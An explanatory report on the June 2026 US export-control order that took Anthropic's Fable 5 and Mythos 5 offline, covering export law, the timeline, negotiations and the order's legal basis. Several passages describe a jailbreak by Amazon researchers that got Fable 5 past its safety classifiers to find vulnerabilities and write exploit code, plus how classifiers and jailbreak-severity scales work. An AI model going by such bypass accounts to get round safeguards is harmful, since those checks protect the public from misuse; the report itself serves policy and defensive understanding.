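# Government pressure on the release of American AI models, and the precedent for export-style control of software

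## What is an export control on AI software?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained an export license. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first time Washington had enforced export controls to govern access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

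An export control is a rule that makes a company ask the government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or shares them with foreigners at home. The main American rules for civilian products with possible military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The rules developed around shipped goods, blueprints and source code, and how well they fit an AI model depends a good deal on how users access it.

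### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and then have little idea who holds the model. They may see a download count and some internet addresses, but they cannot see the copies that people pass on or recall any copy.

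Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells hosted access. A customer sends a prompt through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model generates its answer on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The developer can cut off this access within hours.

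A developer can't easily cut off access to a model by nationality. It usually knows an account's email address, payment card and internet address, which give a fair idea of where somebody is, but export law depends on citizenship and immigration status. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa counts as foreign, while a Chinese citizen with a green card at the next desk does not, and their internet traffic looks the same. The developer also can't see many of the people using its model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that call a model in the background, so that the developer's customer is a company and the person at the keyboard is that company's employee or client. An AI developer could in principle check passports, as banks do, but Anthropic said it could not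 block only foreign persons at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

A developer can also stage a release by opening the model first, or only, to organizations it has picked. Anthropic distributed Mythos 5 this way, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, went to the general public. In a staged release, the developer knows which organizations have access, but only those organizations know which of their employees are foreign. When Commerce relaxed its order on June 26, it listed approved organizations in an annex to a new letter, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and it exempted their foreign employees along with Anthropic's own. Without that exemption, each organization would have had to check its employees' nationality before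 giving them access.

### Licenses and the vocabulary of export

A license requirement makes a transaction illegal until BIS grants a license, so it is not formally a ban. The company applies to BIS and describes the item, the recipient and the use. BIS then approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. Most American software needs no license for most destinations. Where a requirement applies, its severity depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under the section of the EAR that Commerce cited to Anthropic, BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

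Congress defined most of the legal terms for export controls in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. If BIS controls a file of model weights on a server in Oregon, sending that file to a data center in Frankfurt is an *export*, which covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the German holder then sends it to Brazil, that is a *reexport*, and the American rules still apply. Giving it to another firm in Germany, or putting it to a different use there, is an *in-country transfer*.

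A *foreign person* is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of one of a few protected groups, mainly refugees and people with asylum. The term also includes foreign governments, international organizations and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there.

Under US export rules, source code can be exported without leaving the country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in Portland, Oregon, is therefore legally an export to India, or to Canada if the engineer has since become a permanent resident there. The rule excludes object code,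 the compiled form of a program that a machine runs and people can hardly read.

Whether export controls cover access to an AI model depends on the meaning of *release*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines it as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer opening the weights file fits this definition fairly well. The main legal dispute over the June order is whether a member of the public chatting with a hosted model also fits it.

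### A public list and a private letter

Most license requirements come from a published list, the Commerce Control List, which sorts items into numbered entries. Anyone who exports an item that matches an entry must follow its terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amends the list by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, most recently *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. Any company can read that rule, work out whether it applies, and comment for 60 days, although BIS put the rule into effect before taking comments.

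The November rule is about chips in data centers, but it also deleted the list's entry for AI model weights, number 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Biden administration had created that entry in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but took another year and a half to formally rescind it.

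The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is informed" letter to require a license for an item even if it is not on the list. Under *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, BIS may tell one company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a license for stated transactions because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. Other sections of the EAR give BIS similar powers for other risks. The letter binds its recipient at once, with no comment period, and the government does not publish it.

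BIS has sent such letters for years to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A reasonable argument for the practice is that a public proposal to restrict a chip gives buyers months to stockpile it. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that in one case BIS used a letter to prevent such stockpiling while it worked out a policy. The drawback is that no other company learns what standard the recipient failed to meet.

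An "is informed" letter also takes less agreement inside the government than a license does. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, need not sign off on such a letter (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can thus impose a license requirement alone, even though granting a license under it would involve the other departments' review.

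### Penalties

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, anyone who willfully violates an export rule, order or license faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

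Civil penalties do not require willfulness. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $374,474, according to the eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. This 2025 amount still applies because a government shutdown stopped publication of the October 2025 price index, which agencies need to calculate an increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). Commerce can also revoke a company's licenses and bar it from exporting controlled items. It must offer a hearing before imposing any civil penalty.

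For a big seller, the "twice the value" clause matters more than the fixed sum. BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252.5 million, exactly twice the value of the sales. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes the case as unusual because BIS settles most cases for less than the maximum. It is unclear how BIS would count violations for a hosted model. If it treated every foreign account as one violation, ten thousand accounts would expose a developer to about $3.7 billion in fines. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the model had gone out to hundreds of millions of people. The statute also covers anyone who aids a violation or knowingly services an item involved in one, so a cloud company that hosts another company's model could be liable even if the government's letter is addressed to the developer.

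### Who holds which power

Several other offices take part in decisions about new models, mostly through a voluntary review scheme that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Some of these offices have much more legal power than others over a private company's release of a model.

| Office | Legal power over a private release | Part in the voluntary review |
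| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department, through BIS | Can require a license by public rule or private letter, investigate, and fine | Commerce advises through its standards institute, NIST |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing center inside NIST | None | NIST advises on the design |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | None | Advises on the design and on which models qualify |
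| White House science office | None | Advises on the same questions |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | None | Its director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Treasury | Can impose sanctions on dealings with foreign parties | Helps design the scheme; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Pentagon | Can refuse to buy, and can label a supplier a supply-chain risk | Acts through the NSA, which belongs to it |

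Treasury's sanctions power is broad and already covers some cloud services in the Russian case, but it is an awkward way to stop a model. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the underlying statute protects "informational materials" and that Treasury has no equivalent to the "is informed" letter. The Pentagon's label, which it applied to Anthropic in February 2026, affects government buyers and contractors but leaves the developer free to sell to everyone else.

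CAISI cannot block anything itself, but its findings can lead to an order. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had analyzed Anthropic's models itself, he answered that CAISI is responsible for assessments. CAISI is a weak basis for decisions of this size. By November 2026 the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

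The office that signs a rule does not always decide what goes in it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its November chip rule, it said the text was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). That is an odd thing for an agency to put in a press release, and it means the table shows who can sign a rule but not reliably who is in charge.

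### Orders and requests

The June 12 letter was an order, so it created a legal duty, with a penalty for disobeying. A court may later find that the order had no valid legal basis, but until then a company that ignores it risks prosecution.

A company is formally free to refuse a backed request, but both sides know that the government has a power it could use next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, says that in June officials first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Commerce sent the letter only after the company refused. Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. If Sacks has the sequence right, the episode began as a backed request and became an order. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal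 to limit the dissemination of the models".

A company that refuses a bare request from the government loses only some goodwill. NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were close to bare requests. They gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST could not hold back a model it objected to.

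The wording of a request rarely settles which kind it is. The National Cyber Director cannot require a license, but the Commerce Department can, so a developer who gets a polite call from the White House has to consider the whole government's powers, not only the caller's. Timing also matters. The government first used export law to stop a model two weeks before the White House asked OpenAI, in late June 2026, to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model. A call in May asking for a delayed launch came before that precedent existed.

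## What did the government order Anthropic to do in June 2026?

Anthropic unveiled its first Mythos model on April 7, 2026, and gave access to only a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). The model was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks that Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before hackers had a similar model. The company called this program Project Glasswing. It had 12 launch partners, and Anthropic then added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with US security agencies, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

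In late April Anthropic proposed giving roughly 70 more organizations access to Mythos. The White House opposed the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A company spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint", in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection had no legal force, and within weeks the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, according to Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more.

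One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. News accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Officials considered export controls but held off when Anthropic revoked the firm's access, according to a news article that the Office of Rep. Liccardo reposted. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with the controls, but a person close to the company said in the same story, *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic cut the firm off without being threatened. In both accounts, officials considered using export law against Anthropic before the public had seen Fable 5.

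### The launch and the warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to its June 12 statement, it had worked in the weeks before release with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations, which spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a way to disable all the safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were also testing the new model that week. They found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy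 also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* credits Amazon and five other companies with discovering the workaround, but Axios reports only that the other companies called, so it is unclear whether they had found anything themselves.

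Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. One official told Axios that the administration talked to Anthropic for hours, starting early that day, to try to get it to pull the model. People on Anthropic's side describe a call at about 1 p.m. in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and mentioned a national security threat without saying what it was. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, puts the call at 1:15 p.m. Four news organizations reported the deadline, but their sources were unnamed and mostly close to the company. If there was a deadline, it passed at about 2:45 p.m. with the models still up.

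The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to the models. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) describes two phone calls about the letter, based on a US official's account. In the first, Lutnick, acting on President Trump's direction, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the letter was coming. Amodei called back that night after realizing that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick told him that was the goal.

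### The terms of the letter

Letters of this kind normally stay private, but Axios reported this one's existence on the first evening, and Bloomberg published the text four days later, on June 16, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. The main terms are therefore well documented.

Lutnick named two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's older models were unaffected. The company now needed an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants on a specific application, before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times. The requirement applied to exports, reexports, in-country transfers and deemed exports, and the rule on deemed exports covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

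The order covered destinations as well as people, so it appears to have applied even to an American on vacation in France. It did not apply to green-card holders living in the United States, because Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. Much of the early coverage suggested otherwise. Anthropic had written of "any foreign national", and several newspapers reported that only US citizens could keep access. Chris McGuire, a technology official under President Biden, complained to the New York Times that Canadians with green cards could no longer use the best American models. Green-card holders did lose access, but American citizens lost it too.

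Anthropic could apply for a license through BIS's ordinary online portal, mentioning the letter in a box for additional information. It is unclear what such an application would have looked like for a product with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom the company could not have named. Lutnick warned that the penalties for disobeying would be "prompt", according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a reprint of a Reuters story. He set no end date, so the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

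Lutnick gave little explanation. He cited two legal provisions, one of them never used before, and lawyers soon disputed whether either applied. He also cited a risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but did not describe what those users might do with them. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics about the government's concern. The company inferred from conversations with officials, and from a report it believed they had seen, that the concern was a jailbreak.

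### Why Americans lost the models too

In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in the United States. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Guessing would have risked criminal penalties.

With more time, Anthropic could probably have complied more narrowly. It could have shut Fable 5 down on Friday night and reopened it some weeks later to people who had proved their status with a passport or green card. But it would have had to collect documents from an enormous number of people for a restriction it was trying to get lifted within days. Mythos 5 was easier, because only a small number of organizations had it and an employer can usually tell which of its staff are foreign.

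A grace period would have given Anthropic time to build checks or ask BIS what would count as compliance. Officials do not seem to have wanted this. Earlier on Friday they had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models or, on Sacks's account, to fix them, and neither version of the request concerned foreigners. If the US official's report of the evening call is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreign persons to get the models shut down for everyone. That report comes from only one unnamed person, but it is consistent with *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), in which another official told Axios on the night of the order that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

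### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials gave several reasons for the order in its first two days. Sacks wrote on June 13 that the problem was the jailbreak and Amodei's refusal to deal with it. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The official who spoke to Axios wanted time for the government to secure itself, which no fix by Anthropic could have provided. Albergotti (2026) reports a third reason in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

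The jailbreak was probably the main reason for the order, because the administration negotiated with Anthropic about it and lifted the order after the company changed its safeguards. However, the suspicion about China matches the letter's language best.

| Disputed point | Government side | Anthropic side | Who is speaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How serious the bypass was | It made a cyber weapon operable | It exposed minor, known flaws that other public models also find | Sacks and Anthropic, both on the record |
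| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company got no details and never refused a fix | Sacks on the record; people close to Anthropic, unnamed |
| Whether the government approved the launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved it | An unnamed official; Anthropic (Axios) |
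| Whether Amodei was available | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes | Unnamed people on both sides (Fox Business) |
| Whether Chinese access was a reason | It was part of the reason | Officials did not raise it in these talks | An unnamed person; an Anthropic spokesperson (Albergotti) |

Two safeguards keep Fable 5's users from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5: the model's training and a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past them therefore first gains access to tasks that the company blocks only as a precaution.

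Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes tasks that could be either defensive or harmful. A narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic described the jailbreaks reported through the end of June as minor and wrote that nobody had yet found a universal one.

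The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities in its June 12 statement. Its June 30 account also described the exploit code, which makes the officials' alarm easier to understand. By then Anthropic had repeated the work with other models. The same vulnerabilities could be found by three less capable models, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic tested eight models on the exploit, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

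The company ran these tests itself, but other people have given them some support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Commerce to lift the restrictions. The most telling support came from several government officials, who told the New York Times that an Amazon document on the problem was misleading because the abilities it highlighted were also present in OpenAI's best model.

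Less public evidence supports the government's case. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results. The government's strongest argument is that the safeguards were restricting access to unusually dangerous capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set. If one prompt gets past the safeguards on a much more dangerous model, a better prompt might get further, and it is reasonable to worry about that before it happens. Anthropic answers that the technique revealed nothing that only a Mythos-class model can do. It also thinks that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak. If that is right, treating any bypass as grounds for withdrawal would justify withdrawing every model of this class.

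The evidence favors Anthropic on severity but is more even on the alleged refusal. Sacks said under his own name that "Dario refused", but he was out of office and relied on conversations with people inside and outside the administration. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that "this is not a real issue". Anthropic's side says the company asked what the concern was, explained why the finding looked minor, and was happy to discuss it. Both accounts could describe the same phone calls. Anthropic did argue, and it left the models up past the reported deadline.

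People close to Anthropic recall only a demand to withdraw the model, not the choice that Sacks describes. The difference may not have mattered much on the day, because nobody could have completed the eventual fix in 90 minutes. Anthropic had to train a new classifier, and Commerce did not accept the result until more than two weeks after the order.

Anthropic's claim that the government had approved the launch is harder to assess. People briefed on the discussions told the New York Times that Commerce's testing of Fable 5 had raised no significant concerns. A different source told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object", which is weaker than approval. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had made the review voluntary, so even explicit approval would not have been binding. Several people told Fox Business that the government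 had warned Anthropic this launch would be the first test of the new order, so the two sides may have left the same meetings with different ideas of what they had agreed.

Many observers suspected the government was acting on a grudge, since Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial the same day by posting that events had proved the Pentagon right to throw the company out. No document settles what the motive was.

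### How Commerce withdrew the order

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, and officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could get around. On June 18 a group of lawmakers asked Commerce, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), to confirm what kind of notice it had sent and whether it had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process.

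Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The government still did not get guardrails that nobody could get around. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

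The NSA and CAISI, Commerce's testing center, checked the work. The unnamed US official who spoke to Axios said they told Anthropic that its first changes were not good enough, and the company made more. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The two statements can both be true, since a strong system can still have a gap that somebody wants closed, but neither is a published finding by the testers.

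Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. First, on Friday, June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 at a list of approved organizations. Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic describing them as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but Axios reports that he did not elaborate. Fable 5 remained unavailable, as did Mythos 5 for everyone not on the list.

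The government lifted the remaining controls on the evening of Tuesday, June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick wrote, "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", and cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. He addressed this letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had handled much of the technical negotiation, although the first had gone to Amodei. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly and was still coordinating with the government about its remaining partners, including those abroad, although it no longer needed a license.

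Anthropic announced four commitments on the same day:

- For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
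- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company presents these promises partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and the published text of the withdrawal does not make them conditions. But Lutnick had listed a promise of this sort among his reasons on June 26, so they were probably not entirely voluntary. The government also gained a standing offer to test the safeguards as well as the model, which it did not have on June 9.

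Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic's own evidence suggests that Amazon's finding would have scored very low on added ability. In June the two sides had no agreed measure of severity, so their argument over whether the flaw was serious had no obvious way to end unless one side gave in.

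Commerce imposed the order much more easily than the government lifted it. S&P Global reported from Kessler's testimony in July that Commerce had sent the letter without any interagency review. Lifting the order took weeks of meetings with Commerce, the NSA, the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and Treasury, and the heads of various agencies approved the changes one after another. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The executive order had not created an approval requirement, but by July 1 Anthropic had in effect needed approval.

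## Did export control law authorize the order?

Commerce had a respectable argument for stopping Anthropic from sending copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 abroad, but a much weaker one for stopping foreigners from using hosted versions of the models, which was most of what the June 12 order did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence and a section of the ECRA about emerging technology. Either would have been enough on its own, but both apply only to exports, so the order also depended on treating hosted access as an export.

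### The military-intelligence rule

The regulation, § 744.22 of the EAR, is meant to keep American items from the military intelligence services of certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in two embargo groups, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance branch of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" covers only the use of an item to develop, build, run or repair weapons or other military equipment in support of one of those organizations.

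An exporter needs a license whenever it knows that an item is going to such a user or use. Lutnick instead used BIS's power to require a license by letter for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers". That power requires only an unacceptable risk of diversion, not knowledge of an actual spy.

Germany, Canada and Japan are not among the listed countries, but the order covered all of their citizens. The best explanation is that spies from a listed country could hide who they are. A Chinese military unit could rent access through a front company in Frankfurt, and Anthropic would see a German customer with a German credit card. The regulation covers the listed countries' military spies "wherever located", so BIS can take that risk into account.

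That argument supports checking customers in Frankfurt better than it supports cutting all of them off. BIS's earlier letters concerned particular buyers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. "Specific exports" is hard to read as every export of a product to everybody. The application procedure also suggests a narrower purpose. An applicant has to include everything it knows about the military-intelligence user or use, and Anthropic would have had no such information to provide about a Canadian hospital.

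The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. He may not have needed to, because a risk that the item reaches a listed user is enough, whatever that user does with it. Judges tend to defer to the government on how large a security risk is. This part of the order might have survived a court challenge, though a letter about customers with ties to the listed countries would have been much safer.

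### The emerging-technology section

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), belongs to a part of the ECRA about important technologies that the government does not yet control. Under the text reprinted by FindLaw, the President first leads a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop its spread. The public gets notice and a chance to comment. Commerce then controls the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that sets out this process. It may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

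Congress therefore expressly approved "is informed" letters for this purpose, which helps Lutnick. But the agencies must first identify the technology to be controlled, and Kessler testified that Commerce sent the June letter without interagency review. Unless the agencies had identified frontier models in an earlier round, Commerce sent the letter without completing that step.

Congress attached interim controls to technology that the agencies have already identified, so the more natural reading is that a letter covers the months between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation on it. Commerce could answer that officials impose interim controls precisely because a process is not finished. This argument has some force, since a power that had to wait for public comments would be of little use in an emergency.

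Lawyers and officials read the section this way when it was new. A month after the ECRA became law, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explained that the act effectively required an "interagency, regular order process". Commerce began the process that November by asking the public how to identify emerging technologies in 14 broad categories, Ambrose (2018) reported for the American Institute of Physics. Artificial intelligence was one of the categories, but asking for comments on so broad a field does not identify any particular technology within it.

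### A German engineer in California

Even if Commerce is right about both provisions, it still has to show that an export occurred. For example, a German software engineer living in San Jose on a work visa might paste code into Fable 5, running on a server in Oregon, ask it to find the bug and read the answer. Nothing leaves the country, so only the deemed-export rule could apply, and that rule requires someone to have released technology or source code to her.

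The model's weights are the easiest part to classify as technology. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for export controls, and according to the Harvard essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release. But the engineer never gets the weights, which stay on the server in Oregon when she asks her question.

The engineer gets access to Fable 5, but technology in the EAR is information for making or using an item, and the ability to question a model is not information. A release also requires an inspection or exchange that reveals technology, and she learns nothing from her session about how to build Fable 5. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. BIS added that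 a person who sees a piece of equipment does not necessarily learn the technology behind it. When three commenters asked BIS to clarify that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology, it replied that this was already clear.

The engineer's password does not change this. The same 2016 rule treats giving someone a password or key that decrypts technology or software as equivalent to giving them the technology or software itself, if the giver knows that an unlicensed release will result. The engineer's password lets her use a chat window but does not give her access to the weights.

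BIS also wrote in 2016 that the EAR "do not control services as such". It made exceptions for Americans' work on certain missile, biological and chemical weapons projects, and for servicing an item involved in a violation. According to the Harvard essay, BIS had classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

Congress later made an exception in the ECRA, which tells the President to control Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security then added such controls to the EAR by rule. These controls give Commerce a plausible way to stop an American company from serving a Russian military spy without having to show that anything was exported. Lutnick did not cite them, and they would not cover an engineer who has no such connection.

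That leaves the model's answer, which the engineer certainly sees. Whether it is technology depends on what it contains. A recipe or a translated email is not technology, and BIS confirmed in 2016 that information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR. Corrected code is a closer case. The definition is not limited to weapons, so information needed to develop ordinary software can count, and source code can count by itself. But technology that is not on the control list falls into a residual class, EAR99, that rarely needs a license. A letter could impose a license requirement on such technology, but Lutnick's letter imposed one on the models, not on their answers.

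If the engineer goes home to Munich and asks the same question, Commerce no longer needs to show a release to establish an export, because sending any item out of the United States is an export. But only her question and the answer cross the Atlantic, and the model stays in Oregon. If Anthropic or a cloud company ran a copy of the model in Frankfurt, sending the copy there would have been an export, but her chatting with it still would not be.

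### Commerce's best arguments

Suppose instead that she asks for working attack code and gets it. Rozenshtein suggests that the answer might be controlled technology, because it is information necessary to develop or use cyberattack tools that the EAR already covers. This reading avoids the problem of release, since she plainly receives the answer. Commerce would then be controlling what the model writes rather than the model itself.

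The Harvard essay replies that the order named the two models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify which controlled items the answers would help someone develop. A user also has, at most, potential access to answers the model has not yet written. An order limited to attack code would have been easier to defend. It would also have left Fable 5 online and required Anthropic to filter out attack code, which the company was already doing.

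Rozenshtein therefore thinks the case for a complete ban depends on whether the filters work. If they fail often enough, stopping all foreign access might be the only way to stop the controlled answers. Whether they do is a question of fact, and the public evidence from June gives Commerce little support. All eight other models in Anthropic's tests could also produce the one exploit that Amazon's researchers obtained.

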